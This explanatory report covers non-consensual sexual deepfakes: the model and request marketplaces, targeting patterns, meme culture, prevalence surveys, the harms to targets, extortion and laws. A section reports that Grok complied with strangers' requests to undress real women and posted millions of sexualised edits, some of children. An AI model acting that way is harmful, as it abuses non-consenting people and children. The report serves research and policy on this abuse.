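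It is less clear how many of these models produce sexual images. Only 0.1% were tagged "nsfw" ("not safe for work"), but 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to label their models as sexual. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of all images on the site rated "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Those images include cartoons and invented people, so the rise reflects users' tastes more than the targeting of real people.

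The body comes partly from the general-purpose generator and partly from other adapters. Among the model links that 4chan users shared, Cui and colleagues found 1,451 whose publishers described them as sexual. Of these, 864 reproduced a specific person and 587 produced a type of scene or a type of person. A user can combine a model of the target with a model of the scene, which replaces the base video used in a face swap. The developers of the video generator most common on the board said they had filtered unsuitable material out of its training data, but other people retrained it on sexual material. Hobbyists with their own collections can therefore supply the body even when developers filter the original data.

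Some adult film performers have lost control of their faces as well as their scenes. Of the 100 most downloaded AI models of celebrities, 14 reproduced adult film performers.

People who make AI models of celebrities probably do it more out of enthusiasm or for status than for money. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that Civitai users had tipped the makers of all these models a total of about $1,500, or roughly four cents a model, yet one account had uploaded 975 of them.

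The site's paid requests also involved little money. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* covers all 4,847 public requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Rewards averaged $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for the rest, and totaled about $27,000, not counting private payments that some users mentioned in comments.

About 62% of all the requests were for adapters. An adapter made for an innocent portrait can also generate sexual images of its subject, in private and as often as its owner likes, so the 24 openly sexual requests for real people are a minimum. Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but the requests continued, and in May 2025 it extended the ban to the whole site.

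Some of the work has moved to ordinary freelance marketplaces. In *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman (2026) studied Fiverr, whose rules forbid adult content and deepfakes. They searched with 21 phrases, fed the text of each listing to a language model, and found 593 listings for sexual AI services. Of these, 20.7% offered to train a custom model.

The researchers found that 82.8% of the listings had features that could be used to make deepfakes, such as face swapping. But only 1.4% mentioned working from a customer's reference photos, and many sellers offered to create an invented "influencer" for subscription sites, which needn't involve a real target. When the researchers checked the language model's labels by hand, they tested whether it had recognised sexual listings. It wrongly flagged none as sexual but missed more than a quarter of those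 that were. The accuracy they report doesn't cover the label for deepfake risk. They also say that they measured advertisements and can't tell whether any seller made abusive images.

The trade on Fiverr appears young and crowded. Three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025, compared with 28% in the ordinary AI categories. Dawoud and colleagues suggest that the closure of MrDeepFakes that May may have driven some of them there. Or Fiverr may remove forbidden listings over time, leaving mostly recent ones for researchers to find. Fewer than half the listings had made a sale. The researchers estimate that those listings earned an average of $575 each, or roughly $150,000 in total, with more than a fifth going to one seller. Real income was probably higher, because the estimate counts reviews and current orders at each seller's lowest price.

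### Does fame still matter?

If actresses were popular targets partly because so much footage of them exists, tools that need only one photo should lead to more targets with little footage. The best available test is the 4chan data, in which Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos of real people. Of these, 55.8% showed people who weren't celebrities (60.3% of videos and 53.5% of images). Among the 16,876 requests, the share was 74.8%. Their definition of a celebrity included anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. MrDeepFakes required at least ten times as many, so even more of these targets would have counted as private people under its rule.

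The main weakness is the software that separated celebrities from everyone else, which was right on 88 of 100 test images. If every mistake was a celebrity it failed to recognise, non-celebrities would make up about 44% of the images and videos, no longer a majority, but still about 63% of the requests. The finding about requests is therefore more robust.

It is harder to say whether this is a change over time. Cui and colleagues contrast their 55.8% for private targets with 4.7% in earlier research, but that research described a forum that banned private targets. The 4.7% may also be a mistake, since it is exactly the share of Han and colleagues' targets who were not women. A request board also attracts people who can't find what they want elsewhere, and sexual fakes of famous actresses are easy to find, which could raise the share of requests for private people. Private people had also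 been targets from the start.

The share of requests that makers answered is better evidence that footage matters less. They answered 25.2% of requests for celebrities and 21.7% of requests for everyone else, so being unknown gave a woman little protection once somebody had posted her photo.

Personalised models show the opposite pattern. Of the sexual models of specific people that 4chan users shared, 98.6% depicted famous women, 492 of them in all. Building a model takes more pictures and effort than nudifying a photo, and other people will download it only if they recognise the face. A few models depict women who aren't famous, and *Deepfakes on Demand* found one of a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. So people who build models for others to use still mostly choose famous women, while someone with a grudge can nudify a single photo of a woman who isn't famous.

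Cui and colleagues go further and write that users mostly target people in their own social circles. But their software could detect only whether a face was famous, not whether the user knew the person. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue has a little direct evidence. Its researchers collected 109,972 posts from more than 30 platforms and found 45 that named "my girlfriend" as the target and 30 that named "my ex". Others asked for images of sisters and cousins, and one person wanted pictures of a teacher to get her fired. These counts can't be used to estimate how common such requests are, because a search for fixed phrases misses most ways of describing someone, and many of the posts were news or general discussion.

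*Deepfakes on Demand* cites a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. The figure doesn't measure how many people were victims, because a whole school can hear about one picture.

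## How do memes use face swaps, and when does a joke become abuse?

People who make face-swap memes usually choose the clip first. It has to be a scene viewers already know, because they laugh at seeing the wrong person in it. Meme makers therefore have no reason to look for a performer who resembles the target, and a bad match can be funnier than a good one. Viewers of a sexual face swap, by contrast, come for the target and may never have seen the base video.

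### The wrong face in a famous scene

The actor Nicolas Cage became the standard face for these jokes, and people were putting his face on other characters before the software existed. *"Nicolas Cage as Everyone" Meme Replaces All Your Favorite Genre Characters* (2014) shows him in edited pictures as a starship captain and various superheroes. When face-swapping software spread on Reddit, first for pornography, users soon applied it to Cage. In *Redditors Are Putting Nic Cage Into Every Movie Using Machine Learning*, Scott described Cage's face appearing in films he had never acted in. The Daily Dot defined the deepfake meme as typically a clip from a well-known film with one actor's face replaced by another's, and linked Cage's popularity to the intensity of his "freak-out" moments.

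The software made Cage's face move as the original actor's had, which the pasted pictures could not do. Viewers who know him for shouting might now see him deliver another actor's quiet line.

An anonymous maker of film parodies told Digital Trends that they had put a rock star's face into the music video for "Never Gonna Give You Up" to "Rickroll people and blow them away at the same time". Rickrolling is a prank in which people trick each other into opening that video. The maker chose the clip first because everyone knew the prank, then chose the rock star, who suited the singer's role and had interesting features for a face swap.

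### One singer, many faces

In 2017 a YouTuber uploaded a video of himself lip-syncing to "Baka Mitai" ("I've Been a Fool"), a ballad from the karaoke scenes of a video-game series. According to Know Your Meme's *Dame Da Ne / Baka Mitai*, another user turned the song into a template in July 2020, and people used it to make photos of YouTubers, game developers and cartoon characters sing. These were face reenactments rather than face swaps, because the YouTuber's movements animated the faces in the photos. The method needed one still picture, according to Know Your Meme's *Facemorphs*.

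*Memers are making deepfakes, and things are getting weird* (2020), an MIT Technology Review article, followed Grace Windheim, who made a tutorial for a deepfake meme at a video-editing company. The tutorial drew more than 360,000 views within weeks, and TikTok videos with the deepfake hashtag had passed 120 million views. Windheim worried that people could use the same code to make any kind of deepfake, so she and her colleagues decided to teach only specific memes. This did not limit what viewers could do with the code.

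The faces in these videos wobbled visibly, which was part of the humour and kept viewers from mistaking the videos for real footage. The article predicted that deepfakes would become easy to make and nearly undetectable, and they have, so people who make these jokes can no longer rely on them looking fake.

From 2019, phone apps let users upload a photo of their own face and swap it into a scene from a library of film and music clips. The company running the app chooses the clips and can leave out pornography, but it can't easily tell whether the uploaded face belongs to the user.

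OpenAI tried to give people control over their likeness in its Sora video app, which opened in September 2025. People who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves, chose who else could use their likeness, and could later withdraw permission or remove videos that included it. The software generated the whole scene, so there was no original performer whose face was replaced. But the permission covered a person's likeness in general, so a friend could still invent a scene that the person would have refused.

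### Who appears in the jokes

In 2019, the company Deeptrace found that all the targets on the pornographic deepfake sites it examined were women, while 61% of the people in the non-sexual deepfakes on YouTube were men. Women also made up nearly all the targets in the later counts from MrDeepFakes. Many jokes depend on famous film scenes or politics, and both feature plenty of well-known men.

The difference also appears within a single tool. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research organisation AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok posted between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Google's Gemini model sorted the images and recognised a public figure in 6% of them. The six who appeared most often were all men: a president, Musk and four footballers. In images of people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, 81% of the people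 were women. Bouchaud didn't report how often the famous men appeared in bikinis, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### "Put her in a bikini"

Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which has a public account on his social network, X. Users can mention the account in a reply to anyone's post, and Grok answers publicly in the same thread. In December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok. X also added a tool that users opened by clicking on a picture. Ynetnews' *'Grok can put a bikini on anything'* reported that the tool needed no permission from the picture's owner.

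A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture under the original. This was closer to nudification than to face swapping, because it altered the woman's own photo and didn't use a performer's body.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why the public reply mattered. Making and sharing such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photo of the target, generating the image in private, and publishing it somewhere else. The user could still decide not to post the image after generating it. On X, the photo was usually there already, and the request itself caused the image to be published.

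Users had been asking Grok to undress women since at least May 2025. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that interest surged after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. Between 31 December and 8 January it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

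Musk's joke can't be the only cause. The editing feature was new, and 53% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed people in minimal attire, though six of the sample's eight days came before his post. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women's Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) described a trend that began with famous people, including Musk, and quickly spread to people who weren't famous. Some users uploaded photos from outside X to get a bikini version.

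### How many images

Several groups independently counted the images, using different definitions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 and counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or with what looked like sexual fluid on them. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The researcher Genevieve Oh found the highest share, 85%, according to TechSpot.

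| Who counted | Images posted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
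| Genevieve Oh | Early January | Sexualised images | 85% |

The Times figure is lower partly because it covers only women and the reporters chose a conservative estimate. The Center's definition would include an ordinary beach photo and Musk's picture of himself. So the "three million sexualised images" are not necessarily all nudes or all of people who objected, and none of these counts measured consent.

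The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, about 0.5%. It applied that share to roughly 4.6 million images to estimate a total of more than 23,000. Because the count was small, sampling error could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud, looking at a slightly earlier period, confirmed 30 such images among 20,000 by hand, or 0.15%. Even that rate, about a third of the Center's, would mean thousands of images at Grok's scale.

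### Who asked, and who was in the pictures

In Bouchaud's sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 97.5% of the replies came from somebody other than the original poster. The sample covers every kind of question to Grok, and at least a quarter were requests for images. Fontana and colleagues have a more direct measure from later in the year. They confirmed 1,526 conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image and Grok complied. The user claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of these, and the other 1,469 referred to somebody else. As the researchers say, this doesn't prove a lack of consent in each case, because a woman might have given a friend permission. That probably didn't happen often.

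An AI model labelled 80.9% of the targets as feminine in appearance, and people who checked a sample agreed with its labels 99.5% of the time. The breakdown by fame is much less reliable. The model classed 22.7% of targets as private individuals, 23.9% as celebrities and 25.1% as content creators, but its category was correct only 52% of the time. Human checkers also often disagreed about who counted as a private person.

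Some requests were plainly retaliation. Deepfake Watch reports that after an Indian woman criticised the trend, a user in a public thread had Grok edit her display picture, the only photo she had uploaded, to show her in a bikini. X told her that the image broke no rules.

### What the company changed

X restricted Grok's image-making on the platform to paying users on 8 January. The following week it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to create images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither change covered Grok's own app or website.

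Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within days or weeks. The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls the case a critical stress test of whether regulators can enforce that law. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), published an update on its Grok investigation in October.

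The changes had an effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that images of people in minimal attire fell from about half of Grok's output on X to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The company announced its ban on revealing clothing only on the 14th, too late to explain much of the drop. Charging for the feature should reduce the number of images more than the share that are sexual, so some other filter was probably already working.

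Fontana and colleagues measured how much of the practice remained between 19 February and 27 March. X had refused their request for official data access, so they collected about two million public conversations through ten of their own accounts. Of the 50,041 conversations with a generated image they could examine, about 3% contained an intimate image that a user had explicitly requested. That figure can't be compared directly with the January percentages, because explicitly requested intimate images are a narrower category than images of people in swimsuits. The images appeared throughout the five weeks, so X's fixes had not ended the practice. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem persisted.

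By then, nine of the 839 users accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 cases. They averaged about 34 pictures each, which goes beyond joining in a passing joke.

### Humour and fan art as a defence

Some people treated the trend as comedy. TechSpot reproduced a post that contrasted the flying cars people once expected by 2026 with a request to put a man in a bikini. Musk had volunteered to be a subject, and there would have been little to object to if everyone had done the same. Others defended the trend by pointing out that plenty of nudification apps already existed, as PetaPixel noted, but that means only that the harm had other sources too.

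Suvorova (2022), in *Deepfake pornography as a male gaze on fan culture*, argues that deepfake pornography can count as a kind of fan fiction, the stories fans write about existing characters or celebrities. Both grew up in online communities where amateurs teach each other and share their work for free. Both let fans make characters or stars behave as they wish, and much of both is sexual. The main difference she identifies is gender, because women write most fan fiction, largely for other women and about men, while men make deepfake pornography for men and about women.

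That comparison explains why makers may feel like fans, and it fits the MrDeepFakes members who called themselves artists, but it doesn't show that the target has agreed. Suvorova herself puts non-consensual deepfake pornography in what she calls the black zone, and she notes that celebrities clearly object to it. A written story also leaves the reader to imagine the scene, whereas a realistic video shows the target's actual face, and strangers can pass it on without the story around it.

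*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) makes the legal argument that an AI-generated sexual image of a real person doesn't claim that the person did what it shows, and reveals no private material taken from them. That is a serious reason not to treat every such image as libel or a breach of privacy. But a woman who finds a picture altered to undress her in a public reply may object even if nobody believes it is real. One of the women Conger and colleagues quote wrote, "I didn't give you my permission".

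Most of the women interviewed for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) rejected the idea that deepfakes are fun. One called them almost a weapon. Another had used an app to make playful intimate videos with a boyfriend. After they broke up and she married, he sent the videos to her husband. She hadn't agreed to his sharing them, and consent to one use shouldn't count as consent to every later one.

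### A test for jokes

Whether a face-swapped meme is a joke or abuse usually depends on five things: whether viewers can identify a real person, whether the content is sexual, whether that person consented, whether they are a public or private figure, and what effect the image has. The first three matter most. A sexual image of an identifiable person made without their consent is abuse, even if it is meant as a joke or the person is famous. If the image isn't sexual, the person's fame and the image's effect matter more.

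| Image | Sexual? | Consent? | Public figure? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage's face in a famous film scene | No | Usually not | Yes | A joke, unless it deceives or harasses |
| Musk's picture of himself in a bikini | Slightly | Yes | Yes | A joke |
| A stranger's photo with her clothes changed to a bikini | Yes | No | Usually not | Abuse |
| A sexual face swap of an actress, labelled as parody | Yes | No | Yes | Abuse |
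| A teenager's photo with a Nazi uniform added | No | No | No | Harassment |

The last row comes from Bouchaud's report. A girl had posted a picture of herself, and strangers asked Grok for insulting versions as well as sexual ones. A test for nudity alone would have missed some of those requests.

Consent can also make a face swap harmless when its subject is serious. For a 2020 documentary about the persecution of gay people in Chechnya, activists lent their faces to disguise 23 people in hiding, according to MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream* (2020). Both the activists and the people on camera wanted the swap.

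Suvorova sorts deepfakes by whether the participants agreed and whether the maker disclosed the fake. If both are true, the video belongs in her white zone. A British broadcaster's spoof royal Christmas message is in her grey zone, because the broadcaster disclosed the fake but had no permission to use the likeness. Most Cage memes would be in the grey zone too. Requiring consent seems too strict for political satire, because it would let a president block any parody.

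It can be hard to decide whether a borderline image is sexual. Three researchers who labelled 200 of the Grok conversations for Fontana and colleagues agreed substantially but not completely, partly because they differed on what counted as intimate. Many requests changed a picture gradually, by altering clothes or a pose, and each change could look innocent by itself. Politicians were 5.3% of the targets, and newspaper cartoonists have long drawn politicians in undignified clothes. Putting a head of government in a ridiculous costume is easier to defend as satire than making the same edit to a student's holiday photo, but that defence weakens as the image becomes more realistic and more sexual.

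### Laws for swaps that aren't sexual

Laws against intimate images don't cover a Cage meme, so legislators have turned to rights over a person's likeness. The leading US proposal is the NO FAKES Act. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026. It still needed votes in the full Senate and the House of Representatives. The bill would give everyone an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness. It would ban distributing unauthorised deepfakes, or products designed mainly to make them, and require platforms to remove the deepfakes.

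The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries, among other uses, and lets people challenge a removal they think is mistaken. An amendment limits liability when a deepfake resembles a non-famous person by coincidence. But a platform that makes no good-faith effort to remove unauthorised material could owe up to $750,000 for each embodiment of a work, while the bill as reported sets no comparable penalty for wrongly deleting a joke. NetChoice, a lobby group for technology companies, says the bill would push platforms to delete lawful content. Its members would benefit from lighter duties, but the bill does create that incentive, and senators from both parties also raised concerns about free speech. YouTube, TikTok and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support the bill.

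Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025 as a change to copyright law. It would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice published without their permission, with an exception for parody and satire. Like the American bill, it would protect ordinary people as well as celebrities.

For non-sexual deepfakes, the EU's AI Act requires disclosure rather than permission. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make one must disclose that it is artificial. If the work is evidently satirical, artistic or fictional, they must still disclose this, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. The duty doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist's Cage meme would usually need no label.

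Disclosing a face swap can keep viewers from being fooled, but it doesn't help a person who never agreed to appear in it. The EU has addressed the sexual images separately with a ban on nudification tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, according to Vergnolle.

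## What harm is done to the person whose face is used?

A person can be the target of a sexual face swap for years without knowing it. Researchers mostly estimate how many people are targeted through surveys, so their figures include only the targets who found out.

### How many people are targets

The largest survey on the subject is reported in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024). YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. All respondents read a short description of AI that can "swap the faces of pornographic actors with other people's faces". They also answered questions about intimate images of them that others had made, shared or threatened to share since they turned 18. Those who reported a digitally altered image then said whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake.

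By that definition, 2.2% of adults had been targets. 1.2% said somebody had made such a video of them, 1.3% said somebody had posted or sent one, and 1.2% said somebody had threatened to. Some people reported more than one of these. The share of adults targeted was highest in Australia, at 3.7%.

A newer survey, led by RMIT University in Melbourne, found a rate three times as high. Of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, 7% had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). It counted still pictures as well as videos, so it would include nudified photos. The choice of countries explains only part of the gap, because Australia took part in both surveys and its rate in the second was 7.7%, about double its rate in the first.

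It is unclear how much of the rest is real growth, because a change of definition can alter these figures substantially. *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Le and Döring, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which 14.1% of people said somebody had abused them with images digitally altered by any method. That is twice the newest AI figure, which is from four years later.

Adult surveys also leave out what happened to people at school, since they start counting at 18. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, found that 6% of 13- to 17-year-olds in the United States said they had been targets of deepfake nudes. *Synthetic non consensual intimate imagery*, a running list of studies from Indicator, a publication about digital deception, puts that at about a million teenagers.

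| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults in ten countries, 2023 | Deepfake videos that somebody made, shared or threatened to share | 2.2% |
| RMIT, in Xinhua | More than 7,200 adults in three countries | Intimate images made or altered with AI, including threats | 7% |
| 2022 study, in Le and Döring | Respondents in more than one country | Digitally altered images, by any method | 14.1% |
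| Thorn, in Indicator | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Deepfake nudes | 6% |

Image-based sexual abuse as a whole is far more common than deepfake abuse alone. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) used the same ten-country survey and found that 22.6% of adults had experienced some form of it. So in 2023 deepfake videos were involved in roughly one case in ten.

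### Why do more men than women report it?

In the RMIT survey, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women said they had been targets. The ten-country survey also found a higher rate among men. These results are hard to reconcile with the websites, where nearly all the targets are women.

One explanation is extortion, because a blackmailer sends the fake video to the man privately and it never appears on a pornography site. Men may also be better able to recognise deepfakes, since they were almost twice as likely as women to say they were quite familiar with deepfake pornography. And when an experience is rare, a few careless or joking answers make a large difference. If three men in a hundred ticked the wrong box, that would account for almost a third of the 10.2%. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, and they miss women who don't know that men are sharing their pictures.

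Searching websites for people's names doesn't depend on those people knowing about the images or answering a survey. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, looked up 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union on 160 websites that host deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or candid pictures taken without consent. He found 138 women and nine men. After he adjusted for age, seniority, party politics and other factors, women's odds of appearing on the sites were 33 times higher than men's. Women in senior posts, such as ministers and party leaders, were more exposed than their junior colleagues. As a check, he searched for 100 invented names, and the only hits were seven that matched real adult performers.

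A hit didn't always mean a fake image, though. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise for the 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women, about one in six, and four men to deepfake pornography. Manipulated sexual images were online for only eight members, all women, or about one woman in 35. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a person's biography or portrait beside links to nudification tools. Other results were old search listings whose content had gone, or may never have existed.

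The one-in-six figure therefore measures how many women have their names attached to this material, and a voter or journalist who searches for them may see that connection. It is a poor measure of how many fakes exist. The lower figure could still be too low, because searching known websites misses private chats.

### What targets say happens to them

Almost 87% of the targets in the RMIT survey reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. Women reported worse effects than men, including fear for their safety. Umbach, Henry and Beard found that men and women experienced image-based sexual abuse in general at identical rates, but that women also described greater harm from it.

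Not everyone is distressed. In an older survey that Umbach, Henry and Beard review, 957 people described their most significant experience of such abuse. About 61% reported negative feelings such as shame, anger or fear, while 39% felt neutral or positive, for example because they found it funny. Most of those experiences probably involved real pictures. Still, this is a reason for caution about the finding that 87% reported an effect, since an effect could be anything from a bad week to a lost job. Interview studies describe severe effects, including depression, post-traumatic stress, suicidal thoughts, isolation and constantly watching for the images to come back.

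Le and Döring collected 134 Reddit posts, most of them from 2024, in which people described a specific case involving fakes. Targets wrote 32% of the posts, makers 22%, and bystanders 46%. The bystanders had typically discovered the images on someone else's device. Women were the targets in 86% of the posts, and men were the makers in 81%.

Half of the posts described the maker as a current or former friend or acquaintance of the target, 28% as a stranger, and 19% as a partner or ex-partner. For image-based sexual abuse as a whole, by contrast, most victims in the ten-country survey named a current or former partner. The difference makes sense because a real intimate picture usually comes from someone who was allowed to see it, whereas a fake needs only a photo that any acquaintance can find. But the posts aren't a representative sample, and Le and Döring did not screen them for invented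 stories.

In one of seven discussions that researchers read closely, a student who used social media for her work received anonymous messages about fake nude pictures of her, which the sender then passed to people she knew. She was frightened and embarrassed, partly because the pictures were convincing. Another woman noticed that her partner kept visiting nudification sites and learned that he had been making sexual images of her. She described shock and physical distress, and didn't know whether to stay. A few commenters saw little wrong with what he did because the couple were already intimate.

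The fakes also harmed people who weren't in them. One woman found that her partner had made fakes of his former partners, their acquaintances and a mutual friend. She felt disgusted and worth less, and had to decide whether to tell the women in them. Telling them would distress women who didn't know anything was wrong, but if she stayed silent, they couldn't do anything about it.

A paper for the NSW Parliament in Australia mentions a 23-year-old man who reportedly made more than 100 sexual deepfakes of at least 16 public servants in Canberra. Part of the harm in a case like that is to the victims' working lives, because colleagues may have seen the images and nobody can be sure who has.

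### Extortion

Blackmailers can use fakes to threaten people who have never taken an intimate picture. In another of the seven discussions, a man described how scammers had started sexual chats with his cousin, taken pictures from the cousin's social media and turned them into realistic pornographic videos. The cousin paid them repeatedly, terrified that relatives would see the videos, because the shame would have been severe in his culture.

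Henry's *Sextortion* (2024), an analysis of the ten-country survey, found that 14.5% of adults had at some point faced a threat to share intimate images of them, real or fake. Of the same respondents, 1.2% reported a threat involving a deepfake video, so at most about one in twelve of the people threatened had faced a threat of this kind. The survey was done in 2023, and the 1.2% excludes threats involving fake still pictures.

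Some commenters doubted the cousin's story. One wondered why anyone would panic over a leak if the videos were fake. Others suspected that the videos were real and that he was using AI as an excuse. So a target of extortion has to fear that people will believe a fake video even after he tells them it is fake.

### Public life and school

For some women, the fakes are part of an effort to silence them. Caitlin Roper campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls for the Australian group Collective Shout. She told Delaney (2026), in *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'*, that after the group campaigned against video games with rape content, strangers sent her sexual and violent deepfakes of herself along with rape and death threats. They also published the home addresses and phone numbers of Roper and her colleagues. The abuse lasted eight months.

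Threats cause part of the fear in such a campaign, because a threat that includes a home address is frightening without any picture. The fakes add humiliation, and they reach people who would never read the threats. Sophie Maddocks, a researcher Reissman interviewed in *What Is Deepfake Porn and Why Is It Thriving*, thinks fakes of prominent women often serve to silence and shame them. She also worries about teenage girls who have to live with the constant possibility of exposure.

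It is much less certain that women leave public life because of fakes than that they are targets. Shultz's searches show which politicians are exposed, but not how they reacted. He searched only for sitting members, so his data would not include a woman who decided not to stand for parliament because of fakes.

In schools, the viewers are people the target sees every day. Children of the Digital Age's *Sexual Deepfakes in Schools and the Challenges of Reporting Abuse* (2026) describes a typical situation in which a pupil arrives on Monday unaware that classmates spent the weekend forwarding a fake of them. Pupils may also not know where to get help. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, about 60% of teachers and students said their school had not told them how it handles deepfake nudes.

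### The work of getting rid of it

Getting the images removed is largely left to the target. The student in the Reddit discussion sought legal advice, contacted the police, told people publicly that the pictures were fake and asked them to block the accounts. Shultz and colleagues point out that under European rules, a politician must find the images herself and report them, often to small sites based abroad. To find them, she has to search for her own name alongside pornography, and she can never be sure she has found everything.

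In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of people who had experienced any kind of image-based sexual abuse had neither reported it nor told anyone, and 38.8% had reported it to a platform or someone else. In earlier research, people usually stayed silent out of embarrassment, though some said the abuse hadn't bothered them. Targets who did go to the police got little help, according to Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*.

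### How the makers explain it

The Monash report summarises interviews that the criminologist Asher Flynn and others held with makers and targets of sexual deepfakes in Australia. None of the makers had faced legal consequences. Many said that friends had praised their skill at producing realistic fakes, and for some young men making and sharing them was a way to bond or gain status. The makers generally agreed that sexual deepfakes harm people but argued that their own didn't, because they were jokes, the target had brought it on herself, or AI had made it so easy that the blame lay elsewhere.

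The targets in these interviews were often women, particularly when the maker wanted to control or sexualise someone. Makers who targeted men tended to want money or to mock them. This fits the idea that the high rate of victimisation among men in surveys comes partly from extortion and pranks.

Most people who come across this material only watch it. In the ten-country survey, 6.2% of adults had viewed deepfake pornography of a celebrity and 2.9% had viewed it of an ordinary person, while 0.6% said they had made it of an ordinary person. Umbach and others concluded from a later study in three regions that viewing such images seems to have become normal for some people, according to PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*.

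The evidence so far consists of self-reports and what researchers can count. It shows that many targets suffer, and suffer more when the maker is someone close to them. It can't settle whether a fake wrongs someone who isn't upset or never finds out.

### Why does a fake matter if everyone knows it is fake?

Most people think someone whose face is used this way has reason to be upset. Umbach and colleagues asked people in several countries how much they agreed that people shouldn't get upset if someone makes a digitally altered video of them, such as fake pornography, without permission. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, the average was below 2 in every country. Umbach and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Kugler and Pace, whose respondents judged pornographic deepfakes highly harmful and deserving of punishment even when a label said they were fake.

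People disagree about whether a fake intimate image is as bad as a real one. Adults in the ten-country survey were slightly more willing to criminalise sharing real images than sharing fakes, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. But Internet Matters, a British non-profit funded by the internet industry, found that 55% of the teenagers it surveyed thought a deepfake nude would be worse than a real one. A 16-year-old girl explained that a real picture would at least have started with her own decision, but "with a deepfake I didn't choose for that image to be created".

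One psychological explanation, which Fisher (2026) argues for in *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, is that realistic images affect people's emotions and humiliate the target even when viewers know the images are fake. This is plausible, since a film can frighten an audience that knows it is acted. It explains the distress but not what the maker has done wrong, which philosophers and lawyers also want to know.

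Defamation describes the harm well when a fake misleads people about the target and damages her reputation, as with the student whose contacts received convincing fake nudes. It fits poorly when the fake fools nobody, as with many of the Grok bikini pictures. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, writes that the main harm does not lie in deceiving viewers.

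### Is it a breach of privacy?

Targets often describe the experience as exposure, and some say that people have "seen them naked". In *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them* (2026), an article from The Conversation republished by BOOM, the bioethicist Julian Koplin of Monash University and the law academic Neera Bhatia of Deakin University argue that this description is mistaken.

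Sexual privacy protects information particular to a person, such as the details of her body or her sexual history. A face swap or nudified photo contains no such information about the target, because the body isn't hers. It looks realistic only because human bodies are broadly alike. Telling people that somebody probably has nipples doesn't invade her privacy, so neither does a picture that conveys only that.

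Koplin and Bhatia also give a practical reason not to call nudified images a privacy breach. Nudification services sell the fantasy of access to a real woman's body, and calling the output a privacy breach partly endorses that fantasy. The picture would hurt more if targets and viewers believed it revealed something true.

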